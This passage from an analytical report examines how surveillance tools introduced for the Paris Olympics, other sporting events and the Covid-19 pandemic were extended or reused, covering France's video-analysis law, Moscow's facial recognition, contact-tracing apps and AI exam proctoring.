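Calls to continue the French trial began before anyone had published an evaluation. Nuñez spoke in favour of continuing it in September 2024, and in October the new prime minister, Michel Barnier, promised to generalise the policing method used at the Games. The evaluation committee's report became public only in January 2025, less than three months before the permission was due to end.

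Two senators, Françoise Dumont and Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, reviewed the 2023 law for the upper house. They found the results too limited to justify either making the software permanent or abandoning it, which corresponds to the inconclusive result in the model. They recommended continuing the trial in a wider range of places.

Parliament's first attempt to extend the permission failed because legislators had attached it to an unrelated bill on public transport security. The Constitutional Council, which checks French laws against the constitution, struck out the extension on those grounds on 24 April 2025, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a submission to the Council on a later law. The Council ruled on procedure and did not decide whether a longer trial would be justified. The original permission had already expired under its sunset clause on 31 March, so the trial had no legal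 basis for almost a year.

The government tried again with a bill for the 2030 Winter Games. According to a report from the Assemblée nationale, the bill drew on several measures that France had used experimentally or temporarily in 2024. One article made permanent the security checks on temporary workers at transport companies. Article 35 extended the video-analysis trial, and the resulting law of 20 March 2026 allowed it until 31 December 2027. Ministers had presented this extension as preparation for the Games, but it was set to end more than two years before they began, so the trial would have needed another extension to cover them.

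The next extension came almost at once, in a bill called Ripost, after the French for "immediate responses" to disturbances of public order. Most of the bill dealt with matters such as illegal raves, nitrous oxide and stunt driving. The Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026), which the upper house passed on 26 May, extended the trial to 2030 and expanded it to include public places permanently exposed to serious risks. A committee of the lower house deleted this provision, Article 19, but the government restored it through an amendment in the full chamber. A joint committee of both houses agreed a common text on 20 July, and the lower house adopted it the next day as the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026).

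The Constitutional Council approved most of the law on 14 August but struck out several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). Article 19, the video-analysis article, remained in the law and is now Article 50.

The purpose of the trial has not changed. The software may serve only to prevent terrorism and serious harm to people. The range of places has grown a great deal, and so has the time for which a local authority can switch the software on. The version published by the Sénat sets these limits:

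| Where the cameras are | How long one authorisation lasts |
|---|---|
| Exposed events, their surroundings and related public transport | One month, renewable |
| Listed places at risk because of exceptional circumstances | As long as the circumstances are likely to last, up to three months, renewable |
| Listed places permanently at risk | As long as the permission for the cameras themselves |
| Drones | As long as the permission for the drone's cameras |

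La Quadrature du Net warns that three-month authorisations, renewable without limit, could become almost permanent. A single authorisation can last longer for places permanently at risk. French permits for public cameras can last five years, so an authorisation in late 2026 could cover a building until the trial ends, without anyone having to justify a renewal.

The law requires the authority to suspend an authorisation as soon as its conditions no longer hold. This is a real safeguard for a concert or a football match, which soon ends. It offers much less protection at a place that qualifies because of its nature, such as a famous monument, because the place will presumably still qualify next year.

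The meaning of "events" has also widened. The earlier law covered sporting, recreational and cultural events. In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N°907* (2026), which restored Article 19, the government explained that the new wording would also cover political events, such as an international summit. The interior minister decides which buildings and places go on the list. The government gave a tourist site as an example, but La Quadrature du Net reported in September 2026 that the list was still unknown.

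### Shops and town halls

A trial can also encourage people to seek permission for different uses. Paul Midy, a deputy from President Macron's party, proposed a bill to let shops use software that analyses customers' movements. In the version the Assemblée nationale adopted, the software would detect predefined events that suggest a risk of theft, and shops would have to inform the public. An amendment modelled the bill's safeguards on those of the Olympic trial, including a public evaluation report and a decree issued after the data protection authority had given its opinion.

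Copying the safeguards was sensible, but the evidence from the Olympics does not apply to shops, where the task, the setting, the operators and the consequence of an alert all differ from those of the trial. The software at the Games was used to detect events such as fires and crowd surges, and police or transport staff dealt with the alerts. A shop system has to distinguish a thief from a customer who puts a phone in a pocket, and a shop assistant or a guard decides what to do next.

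When the shop bill stalled, *Amendement N°844* (Midy, Marion and colleagues, 2026) added that bill's content to the Ripost bill, but the joint committee removed it. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Caure, Albertini and colleagues, 2026) records that Isabelle Florennes, a Senate negotiator, considered the clause risky for privacy, while Vincent Caure, a negotiator for the lower house, supported it. According to La Quadrature du Net, shops still widely install such software, although the data protection authority and France's highest administrative court have found it illegal.

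Some towns have also used video analysis outside the trial. French law does allow investigators to run software on recorded footage in a criminal case, at the request of the judicial authorities and under the supervision of the data protection authority, according to a report from the Assemblée nationale. That authority issued several formal notices in December 2024 over video-analysis software that the state and municipalities were using. In January 2025 the administrative court in Grenoble ordered the town of Moirans to stop using BriefCam, a program that searches recordings for people or vehicles with particular features.

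An expiry date does little to stop uses like these, because it ends a legal permission that the town may never have had. Regulators have to find out that the software is running, usually through an inspection or a complaint.

### What a longer trial could measure

The case for extending the French trial is stronger than its critics tend to allow. The Games were an unusual place for a test, with huge crowds and far more police than normal. In *Amendement N°907* the government argued that more varied and more frequent settings would provide useful lessons for the final evaluation. Though incomplete, this argument is correct, because officials can't find out how the software performs at a railway station on an ordinary day without testing it in those conditions.

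To represent this argument in the model, suppose that a good review leads to permanent adoption, a bad one ends the trial, and an inconclusive one leads to another round. After one round, 20% of systems are adopted, 20% are stopped and 60% remain undecided. After three rounds, about 39% are adopted, 39% are stopped and 22% remain undecided. Repeated trials therefore settle most cases and stop as many systems as they approve, but only if each new round has a fair chance of producing a conclusive review.

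Whether it does depends partly on the number of real incidents. Suppose evaluators want to estimate what share of fires the software detects, to within 10 percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence level, and the true share is 80%. The number of fires they need is

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 62

Evaluators can learn about rare incidents much faster by adding sites than by extending the trial. If each site has one fire a month, a trial at a single site would take more than five years to record enough fires, whereas a trial at 20 sites would take just over three months. Evaluators could also stage some incidents, although a staged fire may be easier to detect than a real one. No trial of plausible size will include enough terrorist attacks to show whether the software prevents them.

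More incidents help only if someone also checks footage without alerts for incidents the software missed. The Ripost law changes the trial's end date, its locations and the length of authorisations, but not what evaluators must measure.

The same law also creates a three-year experiment in which police software looks for suspicious vehicle movements in number-plate records, and Parliament set more specific evaluation duties for it than for video analysis. Evaluators must report on its effectiveness in the last six months, including how many movements were detected and how many investigations were opened as a result. The required figures do not include suspicious vehicles that the software missed or innocent drivers whom it flagged. The decree that sets the search criteria will also remain unpublished, so outsiders will find it hard to judge the results.

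Staffing is the hardest question for a longer video trial. Sacha Houlié, a deputy who had supported the 2024 trial, told the joint committee that its evaluation had changed his mind. According to Caure and colleagues, he thinks the software is effective only when security forces are mobilised in exceptional numbers. He also said it could mistake headlights for a fire and a homeless person asleep in a metro station for a suspicious package. He was arguing against the shop clause, but he said he could not understand why anyone would want to extend this kind of surveillance at all.

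A further trial could test Houlié's claim about staffing. Evaluators would compare similar sites with and without the software, at ordinary staffing levels, and record how quickly someone dealt with each incident. They would need to choose the sites before the software was installed, because a station that has used it for two years no longer shows what would happen without it. Authorising it at every listed place at once would leave few comparable sites without it. In September 2026 La Quadrature du Net was still asking whether the government would reappoint the evaluation committee.

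## Security systems left behind by other Games and tournaments

The French trial added software to existing cameras. Other host cities have bought cameras, networks and control rooms for a sporting event and kept them afterwards. Researchers call the lasting effects *security legacies*. *Algorithmic Olympics* (Zatsepina and Lee Ludvigsen, 2025) uses Richard Giulianotti and Francisco Klauser's definition, which covers security strategies and impacts that "continue to have significance beyond the life of the sport event".

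Much of the security equipment that hosts leave behind does not use AI. A camera that sends pictures to a guard's screen becomes part of an AI system only when somebody connects software that analyses the pictures, which may happen years after the event.

Zatsepina and Lee Ludvigsen also report that few scholars have tracked how long these legacies last or how they spread. Nobody knows what share of event security systems remain in place afterward, and the famous cases are probably the ones where something stayed.

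### Why later uses cost little

Suppose a host city spends $20 million of event money on 1,000 cameras and a control room that will last ten years, and running them costs $1 million a year. Including the purchase, the system costs $3 million a year. A traffic-monitoring scheme worth $1.5 million a year would not have justified buying it, but once the event has paid for the system, the scheme is worth more than the $1 million running cost. Analysis software at $200 per camera would add only $200,000 a year. A proper local test of that software could easily cost more than the first year's licence, so the city may be tempted to skip it.

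The calculation leaves out the people on camera, and it takes for granted that the software works.

The money to buy these systems often comes from outside the city as well. The US government put more than $1 billion into security for the 2026 men's football World Cup, according to *World Cup Propels Surveillance To New Heights* (2026), a Techdirt article by the privacy lawyer Anne Toomey McKenna. Her impression as a practitioner is that surveillance systems "rarely go away" once they are in place, but some of the cases below contradict this.

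The software may come with the cameras, as it does in Dallas. Comelit, an Italian manufacturer, advertises that the cameras it installed at a venue for the 2026 Winter Olympics can count people, detect intruders and recognise faces. The advertisement does not show that anyone switched on facial recognition there.

### Moscow from 2017 to the Strasbourg ruling

Moscow's system is the best-documented case of expansion, largely because one of the people it helped catch took Russia to court. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the city had live facial recognition on more than 3,000 cameras in September 2017. In spring 2018, shortly before Russia hosted the World Cup, the city installed facial recognition cameras in the underground. NtechLab, the Russian company that supplied the software, later credited it with helping police detain more than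 180 people during the tournament. Like the arrest count from Croydon, this figure does not measure the software's accuracy.

A government decree of April 2017 on transport security provided the legal basis for the underground cameras. It required the highest-risk stations to have video systems that could identify "target persons" at checkpoints, and it gave the police and the security service access to the data. The decree did not limit the cameras to the World Cup, so their legal basis did not end with the tournament.

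The mayor said the city tested a live system in 2019, about a year after the cameras were installed in the underground. The Court's account of the rollout includes no accuracy figures from that test or any other.

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a political activist facing up to five years in prison. The figure held a banner about the case. Police found pictures of the protest on Telegram, identified Glukhin within two days, and arrested him at a station a week after the protest. He said officers told him that the facial recognition cameras had picked him out. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object". Police therefore appear to have used the system against a peaceful protester in the same year that, by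 the mayor's account, the city was still testing it.

By September 2020 the software ran on all of Moscow's roughly 175,000 cameras, more than 50 times as many as three years earlier. That spring the police had also used it to enforce quarantine, and said they had caught about 200 people breaking it. The watchlist now included people told to stay at home as well as suspected criminals. Russian law generally required written consent for processing biometric data. The exceptions the Court names include defence, transport security and the administration of justice but not public health, although its list is not exhaustive.

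A test from 2019 would also have been a poor guide to how well Moscow's cameras recognised passengers wearing masks during the pandemic. In July 2020 the US standards agency NIST tested 89 facial recognition programs from before the pandemic on photographs with digitally added masks. Even the best failed to match about 5% of masked faces to unmasked photographs of the same person.

Police also began to detain more protesters after protests had ended. The Court quotes OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, which counted 219 such detentions in 2018, mostly isolated cases, and found that police began to use the tactic widely in 2020. OVD-Info attributes the increase to facial recognition and the monitoring of social networks, but its evidence is mostly indirect because police files rarely mention the technology.

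Glukhin had the same difficulty, since Russian law did not require police to record their use of facial recognition. The Court nevertheless accepted that they had used it, because officers had identified him quickly without explaining how and the Russian government did not deny his account. In July 2023 the Court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages.

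The Court accepted that the police measures had some basis in Russian law but had "strong doubts" about the quality of that law. The law set no limits on when or why police could use facial recognition, or on whom they could target. It allowed them to process biometric data for any offence, however minor. Each new use in Moscow could therefore go ahead without the kind of legal amendment that French legislators have had to make.

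The judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* does not prohibit facial recognition. Cocito (2024), in a commentary also titled *Glukhin v. Russia*, interprets the judgment as requiring detailed rules and adequate safeguards against arbitrary use. The judges said that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification, but they decided only whether its use against Glukhin was justified. Russia had ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so the reasoning is likely to matter more in countries still bound by the Convention.

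Moscow had started before the World Cup and might well have covered the city without it. The tournament gave the software a large and popular early use, but the lack of any limit on what it could be used for probably did more to make the later uses possible.

### Athens: the software failed and the cameras stayed

For the 2004 Olympics, Greece ordered a surveillance network known as C4I, which was supposed to link cameras, vehicles, radios and command centres. The trade magazine Building called it the largest of its kind in the world, with 1,660 cameras and 68 command centres. CBS News' *Big Brother Goes To The Olympics* described software that would pick out words and phrases from camera audio and communications traffic.

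*Security and Surveillance in the Athens 2004 Olympics* (Samatas, 2007) found that the American contractor, SAIC, missed its deadline to deliver an acceptably tested security system for the Games. Security staff fell back on conventional methods, so the absence of a major attack is not evidence that the technology prevented one. Officials and the Greek media kept the failure quiet during the Games. Greece had bought the system partly for policing and traffic control afterwards, but *The 'Super-Panopticon' Scandal of Athens 2004 Olympics and its Legacy* (Samatas, 2014) says that it still did not work long after the Games.

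The ordinary cameras did work, and Greeks argued about them for years. After the London bombings of July 2005, Greek police asked to use footage from 293 Olympic street cameras to fight crime. According to Security Info Watch's *Greek Authorities* (2005), the national data protection authority refused and renewed the permit only for traffic management, until May 2006. Anarchist arsonists also damaged or destroyed more than 50 street cameras in a year.

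*From thought control to traffic control* (Samatas, 2008) attributes the resistance mainly to memories of police-state surveillance. *Surveillance in Athens 2004 and Beijing 2008* (Samatas, 2011) compares Greece with China and finds that the Chinese authorities had used their Olympic systems to reinforce control of the population. The equipment was reusable in both countries, but Greece had a regulator that could refuse to allow reuse and a public that supported refusal.

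A limit on what a system may be used for needs someone who can enforce it against the police. In November 2007, Greek police used the cameras to watch a demonstration despite the authority's restrictions, and the authority's president and several members resigned in protest.

### London, Rio and Tokyo

London already had a dense camera network before the 2012 Olympics, and the Games added to it. Their lasting effect is hard to isolate because the city would have replaced and added cameras anyway. The army did remove the surface-to-air missiles it had placed at six sites, including the roof of a block of flats. The Metropolitan Police first tried live facial recognition at a carnival in 2016, so the software now spreading through London was not simply left over from the Olympics.

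Jules Boykoff and Pete Fussey studied London's "shadow legacies" in 2014. *‘For me, the most important issue is the games themselves’* (Talbot and Lee Ludvigsen, 2026) quotes Boykoff and Fussey's warning that authorities can use Olympic security against minor disorder and political dissent. The warning applies to ordinary cameras and police powers as much as to AI.

Brazil opened an integrated command centre in Rio de Janeiro in 2013, ahead of the 2014 World Cup, and used it again for the 2016 Olympics. In 2019 the state's military police began a facial recognition pilot that sent camera images to the centre. That July, officers in Copacabana detained a woman whom the software had matched to a murder suspect. She was the wrong person, and the real suspect was already in prison, so the watchlist was also out of date. Years of successful event coordination at the centre could not have revealed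 either the software's false match or the outdated watchlist.

Tokyo was the first Olympic host to use facial recognition as a security measure, according to Zatsepina and Lee Ludvigsen. The Games took place in 2021, almost without spectators because of Covid-19. Talbot and Lee Ludvigsen call the AI surveillance there "somewhat redundant". The lack of crowds also made the Games a poor test of how the surveillance would work in a full stadium.

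Security systems can also spread to places that never hosted the event. Zatsepina and Lee Ludvigsen recount that Ecuadorian officials visited the 2008 Beijing Olympics, liked the surveillance equipment and bought the same kind. Visiting officials can see that the equipment runs, but they seldom see how often it is wrong. Sottile (2024), in *Riconoscimento facciale negli stadi*, describes a facial recognition pilot at a football event in Wales as a failure that still encouraged stadiums in other cities to use the technology, sometimes just to shorten queues.

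### Milan-Cortina and a stadium in Rome

Security at the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina was mostly conventional. PBS's *Italy braces for Winter Olympics with increased security* reported about 6,000 personnel, including snipers and bomb disposal experts. Drones and inspection robots supported them, according to Daily Sabah's *Italy asserts full control of Olympic security amid ICE backlash*. Reuters' *Olympics-Italy rolls out 24/7 command centre for Winter Games security plan* (2026) described the round-the-clock command centre in Rome that coordinated the operation.

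Fondazione Milano Cortina 2026's *Privacy Policy* says that the organisers gradually deleted personal data after the Games, except what they needed for purposes such as existing ticket contracts. The policy covers the organisers' records and does not show what data the police or venue owners kept.

The security system at another Italian venue, Rome's Olympic Stadium, grew beyond its approved use. Rijtano (2026), in *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome’s Olympic Stadium*, reports that the data protection authority approved a plan in 2016 to compare footage of trouble in the stands with entrance photographs linked to tickets. In 2021 a new supplier installed facial recognition software. When it was active, cameras took seven photographs of every person who entered, and the system stored them for seven days with names, dates of birth and seat numbers.

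An anonymous source told Rijtano that the new software may have created biometric data on all spectators in advance, which the 2016 design did not do. Inspectors could not determine from their records whether this was true. They also found contradictory accounts of whether the system worked in real time. They had first inspected it in August 2024, three years after its installation.

In March 2025 the interior minister assured the Senate that the system complied with privacy rules. Two months later the authority demanded that the ministry suspend it because it lacked an adequate legal basis, and the ministry did so the next day. The system was still off in September 2026, but a decree the government approved in August could allow it to return.

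Rijtano also obtained a video of a surveillance trade show in June 2026. A manager from Sio, an Italian wiretapping company, told officials there about a 2014 test at the same stadium that aimed to find five targets among 22,000 football fans. The company group told Rijtano that nobody had identified all 22,000 fans and that it now uses different technology. A buyer who judged the current product by this test would be relying on a result from other software.

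### The 2026 World Cup and Los Angeles 2028

The World Cup in the United States, Canada and Mexico left a more mixed record. Techdirt reports that stadiums had facial recognition cameras, which are AI systems, and that Dallas and New Jersey had robot dogs with cameras. New York and other states used federal money to expand their police drone fleets, which will remain useful to the police. Much of the rest was temporary labour, since officers on overtime go back to normal shifts. Vancouver's police, for example, made their largest deployment ever and brought down 40 drones, according to The Canadian Press' *Vancouver police tell of drones, drunks and record deployment* (2026).

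Seattle shut off its stadium-area surveillance cameras on 7 July, the day after its last World Cup match. Mayor Katie Wilson had decided against using them but changed her mind after a briefing from the police and the FBI, according to Howie and Radil (2026) in *Seattle will turn on stadium-area cameras during World Cup after all*. Her office planned to activate them on 12 June, according to Murphy Winter (2026) in *What We Know About Wilson’s Temporary Expansion of CCTV Program*. KIRO 7's *Surveillance cameras in Seattle’s Stadium District shut off after FIFA World Cup* (2026) reports that an independent audit of all police camera policies was due in the autumn.

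Seattle's decision concerned ordinary video surveillance, so it is weak evidence about what a city would do with AI software that its police had come to rely on. Switching cameras off is also easier to reverse than taking them down. Still, the mayor had called the use temporary and ended it within a month, even though the purchase was already paid for.

Congress set aside $1 billion in July 2025 for security at the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics, but it is unclear how much AI the city will use. Zatsepina and Lee Ludvigsen treat this as an open question and argue that a decision not to use AI surveillance would also be worth studying, because it might show which laws or campaigns had led to that decision.

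## Pandemic tools that were reused, and those that were shut down

Seattle could switch off its cameras the day after its last World Cup match because the date of that match was known in advance. In the spring of 2020, nobody knew when the Covid-19 pandemic would end, so governments that introduced digital tools to fight it could only promise to stop using them once they no longer needed them. An official would later have to decide when that was.

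Most of these tools were not AI. They kept records and applied fairly simple rules. But several countries faced the same emergency at the same time with different designs, which makes comparison easier than with sporting events. (Moscow went the other way and turned cameras it already had on people in quarantine.)

| Tool | What officials could reach | What the public heard | Other uses | How it ended |
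|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether, Singapore: logged which users came near each other | Users' identities, and their contacts after an upload or a police order | Only for contact tracing | One police request | Government deleted the data by February 2024, except for one murder case |
| Luca, Germany: logged visits to restaurants and venues | Names, addresses, phone numbers and visit times | Decryption only after an infection | Police in Mainz got 21 guests' details | Bavaria dropped it in January 2022 |
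| Health codes, China: decided who could enter buildings and travel | Identity, health and travel data, and the colour of the code | Only for disease control | Officials in Henan blocked 1,317 bank customers | Some regions deleted the data, others kept the codes |
| Apple-Google exposure notification: warned people near an infected user | Random keys from infected users | Phones do the matching | None publicly known | Countries closed their apps, mostly in 2022 and 2023 |

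### Singapore's promise and its police

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. The app, and later a wearable token, used Bluetooth to record which other users came close. Each device encrypted this record and deleted entries after 25 days. Users who tested positive uploaded their records to the health ministry, which could identify their contacts because it also held users' registration details. According to GovTech's *9 geeky myth busting facts you need to know about TraceTogether*, users at first registered with a mobile number. From June 2020, the registration details also included a national identity number.

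That month Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, assured parliament that "this data is only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). Smart Nation's official factsheet, *Digital tools for effective contact tracing*, included the same promise.

The promise proved wrong on 4 January 2021, when Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, told an MP that the police could obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether's (Tan, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). The power came from the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC), which also covers phone and bank records, and it applied to TraceTogether data without any new police power or change to the app. Balakrishnan admitted the next day, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC" (*Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, 2021).

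Within a month, Parliament used an urgent procedure to take up a bill limiting that power. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), the police could use the data only for seven categories of serious offence, such as murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misused the data risked two years in prison. Only weeks after a public outcry over police access, some MPs wanted to extend it to more offences, including molestation. Tan, in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), agreed that the data would help solve those crimes but refused to add them.

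The police had asked for TraceTogether data once, over a murder in May 2020, and got nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (Shanmugam, 2022) reported that this was still the only request as of April 2022. The health ministry stopped all uploads the same month.

The law required deletion after the pandemic but set no date. A minister had to name the day on which Singapore no longer needed the system, and he chose 5 January 2024, twenty months after the last upload. The government then deleted the remaining data and dismantled the servers, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The only TraceTogether data to survive are from the murder case, where, by Tan's account, they did not help the investigation. The police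 will keep them indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence.

### A simulated infection in Mainz

The Luca app replaced the paper lists on which German restaurants had to record their guests. It stored each guest's name, address, phone number and length of stay. It encrypted the data twice, and decrypting them required both the venue and the local health office. The app's operator told the public that the data would be decrypted only in case of infection.

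On 29 November 2021 a man in Mainz fell while leaving a restaurant and died some days later. Police wanted witnesses, and at their request the health office reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant and so released the contact details of 21 guests (Murphy, 2022, *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*).

The encryption worked as designed and kept out anyone without the keys, but the health office was supposed to have access, and the software could not check whether an infection was real. German law already barred other uses of the data, so this failure also differed from Singapore's. Prosecutors apologised and confirmed that they had lacked a sufficient legal basis, and the state data protection commissioner opened proceedings.

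Two weeks later Bavaria dropped Luca in favour of anonymous tracing. *Bayern setzt künftig auf anonymisierte Corona-Kontaktverfolgung* (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2022) gives the Omicron variant as the main reason, so the decision may have had little to do with Mainz. According to a paper of the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament, Bavarian police units knew of no case in which they had used Luca data themselves, but they had not searched their files by hand.

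### Red codes for bank customers

China's health codes were more powerful than either app because they controlled where people could go. *China's COVID Apps* (Zhong, 2022) explains that the systems combined data from health authorities, public transport and customs, and showed each person a green, yellow or red code. Red was for infected people and their close contacts. Most public places admitted only people with green codes.

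In April 2022 four small banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Customers began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest, and in June many found that their health codes had turned red. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that officials had given red codes to 1,317 customers, of whom only 446 were in the city. One woman said the codes of four relatives registered at her address had turned red too.

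The city punished five officials, two of whom had made the decision "without authorization". It did not explain how they had obtained the banks' customer data. Three weeks later, some customers' health codes turned red again, and the city blamed a system upgrade. One woman's code turned green within minutes of her calling the city hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022).

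Deleting old health records would not have prevented any of this, because the officials needed only a list of names from outside the system and the ability to change a colour in it.

Early in the pandemic, national rules barred the use of data collected for it for other purposes. A 2021 State Council document also required authorities to destroy the codes afterwards or have them "properly handled", which gave them wide discretion. When China ended its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, regions treated the codes differently. Guangdong deleted its health-code data, and the city of Wuxi deleted a billion items and shut 40 apps. Shanghai's data centre said the city kept its code because it had other uses in public administration. Beijing and Guizhou merged theirs into government service platforms. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted in the South China Morning Post's *What does China plan to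 do with mountain of personal health code*, said the law clearly barred the authorities from keeping the data, but that its enforcement was "very weak".

### How phones did the matching themselves

Apple and Google released their exposure notification system in May 2020, and dozens of countries and US states built apps on it. Singapore decided against it in June. The system works like this:

1. Every day the phone generates a random key, which it keeps to itself.
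2. From that key it computes a different identifier for each ten-minute interval, 144 a day, and broadcasts the current one over Bluetooth. Without the key, nobody can tell that two identifiers came from the same phone.
3. Nearby phones store the identifiers they hear, with the signal strength, for about two weeks.
4. Someone who tests positive can agree to upload the daily keys for the past two weeks, at most 14 of them.
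5. A server publishes these keys, and every phone with the app downloads them.
6. Each phone recomputes the identifiers, up to 14 × 144 = 2,016 per infected person, and looks for them in its own list. If it finds enough of them at close range, it warns its owner.

The server never receives data on who met whom. Police who seized it would get a list of random keys from infected people, without names or places. To find out whether two people had met, they would need data from the phones.

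9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) says the contrast with Luca arises because the Apple-Google system does not track location. That is true, but it cannot be the whole reason, because TraceTogether did not track location either. The larger difference is that the Apple-Google system matched contacts on the phone, while the health ministry did the matching for TraceTogether.

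The companies also enforced limits in April 2021, when they blocked an update to the app for England and Wales that would have asked infected users to upload a list of venues they had visited. Researchers found that same month, however, that Android phones wrote the identifiers to system logs that some preinstalled apps could read.

These apps were fairly easy to close. Their keys were useful for only two weeks, so officials had no large archive to argue over. The Netherlands switched off its app in April 2022, England and Wales switched off theirs in April 2023, and Germany made its app dormant that June. Norway had a harder time with its first app, which collected location data centrally. Norway stopped the app in June 2020, after the data protection authority objected, and deleted the data.

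### The argument for police access

Balakrishnan argued that it is unreasonable to deny police a whole class of data when lives are at stake. Tan gave the example of a terrorist attack, after which contact data might identify accomplices before they struck again. The argument is serious because police can already get bank and phone records, which are often more revealing than a list of Bluetooth encounters. A murder victim's family might reasonably ask why contact data is treated differently.

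Contact tracing depends on people's willingness to take part. Gerald Giam, an opposition MP in Singapore, warned in *TraceTogether and police investigations* that police access could put people off. The effect could be large because both people in an encounter need the app. If a share *p* of the population uses it, and people mix at random, it records about *p*² of encounters. At Singapore's 78% participation, that is 61%, but at 70% it would be 49%.

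Participation showed no such fall and had passed 80% by February 2021. But that figure counts everyone who had downloaded the app or collected a token, whether or not they kept it switched on, and the government had announced plans to require TraceTogether for entry to many venues. There is just as little evidence of a benefit, since only one request was made and it produced no useful data.

A second difficulty is that a record good enough for contact tracing may be poor evidence of a crime. Bluetooth signals pass through some walls, so two neighbours might appear to have met. That mistake sends somebody into quarantine unnecessarily during a pandemic, but it could make them a suspect in a murder inquiry.

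A narrow exception for serious crime seems defensible if the government announces it before people sign up. Singapore's eventual law came close to that, requiring senior police approval and covering only a short list of offences, but it passed almost a year after the app launched.

### What the reused tools had in common

In all three cases of reuse, an official could access data about identifiable people or change their status. Central storage made that easier. TraceTogether kept most of its records on users' devices, but the police could still order someone to hand over a device.

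General police powers mattered only in Singapore. In Mainz and Henan, officials broke existing rules. A legal ban can still help. Australia's app also sent records of infected users' contacts to a central database, but a law of May 2020 made it a crime to use those records for anything except tracing and a few related purposes. No police use became known before the government shut the app down in 2022.

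Because Shanghai's health code had no deletion date, the city could keep it after its original purpose had gone. The lack of a deletion date did not cause the reuse in Mainz, where police acted within weeks. A deletion date therefore protects against the gradual expansion of a tool's use, but not against officials who reuse it quickly.

As with the sporting events, the known cases are not a fair sample, so they cannot show how likely reuse is with any given design. They are also an imperfect guide to AI systems. Deleting contact records removes most of the risk from them, but a model can keep what it learned from data its owner has deleted, and a camera can get a new function without any stored data. Contact-tracing apps also needed millions of people to carry them, and people stopped once they no longer saw the point. Cameras do not need that cooperation, and in practice neither does software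 that students must install to sit an exam.

### Remote exam proctoring

When campuses closed, universities needed a way to supervise exams at home. In an April 2020 poll by the nonprofit Educause, 54% of higher education institutions were using remote proctoring, according to Insight Into Diversity's *Students Raise Concerns About Equity and Privacy of Online Exam Technology*. Many remote proctoring products use AI to look for signs of cheating.

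Proctorio, a program common at Dutch universities, first uses face detection to check through the webcam that somebody is there, without identifying who it is. During the exam, it tracks measures such as head and eye movements, sound, keystrokes and clicks away from the exam page. It adds these up, using weights that the teacher can adjust, to give a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, 60 or more counts as high. It also counts "abnormalities", the ways in which a student differs from the group average, so the same behaviour might be flagged in one class but not in another.

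A teacher is then supposed to review the recordings. Eindhoven University of Technology recommended always checking the 20% of students with the highest scores. If 10 students out of 500 cheat, the teacher would have to watch 100 recordings, and at least 90 would be of honest students.

Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, ran a controlled test at the University of Twente, which had decided early on not to rely on online proctoring. Thirty computer science students took a mock exam, six of them with instructions to cheat. Proctorio flagged none of the six, and human reviewers caught one. The software also flagged none of the honest students, including five who had agreed to act nervously. Bergmans and colleagues compared proctoring to a placebo, since it might deter cheating because students believe it works.

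The sample of six cheaters was tiny. A program that caught 39% of cheats would miss all six about one time in twenty. These students were also far more skilled with computers than most. Even so, this was a basic test, and universities were already relying on such software without good evidence that it could pass. A 2024 review, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, still found little peer-reviewed evidence that remote proctoring detects cheating.

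*Online proctored assessment during COVID-19* found no suspicious rise in grades in a Dutch economics programme compared with exams in a hall, which is some evidence that cheating did not increase under online proctoring. Proctoring could have produced this result by deterring cheating as well as by detecting it, and the comparison cannot show what the AI contributed.

The software can also treat students unequally. The 2024 review cites a study in which one program's face detection was significantly more likely to flag darker-skinned women than men or lighter-skinned women. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at VU Amsterdam, got messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark" when she tried to log in, and during some exams the software locked her out and made her start again.

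Pocornie took the university to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In December 2022 the institute decided that she had shown enough to presume discrimination. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) reports that no one had done this for an algorithm before. The university then had to prove that it had not discriminated. It had relied on an unpublished test commissioned by Proctorio and on its own incomplete login data.

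In October 2023 the institute issued a non-binding ruling that the university had not discriminated by using the software. The university had shown that her problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. But the institute found that the university had discriminated by taking seven months to deal with her complaint. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group that had criticised the university's evidence, regretted in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) that the institute had judged only her case and not the software in general.

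Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reports that the institute did not fault the university for failing to test the software for bias beforehand. The institute accepted that the university was under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on what Proctorio told it. That is a fair excuse for a hurried decision in 2020, but a poor one for still using the software three years later.

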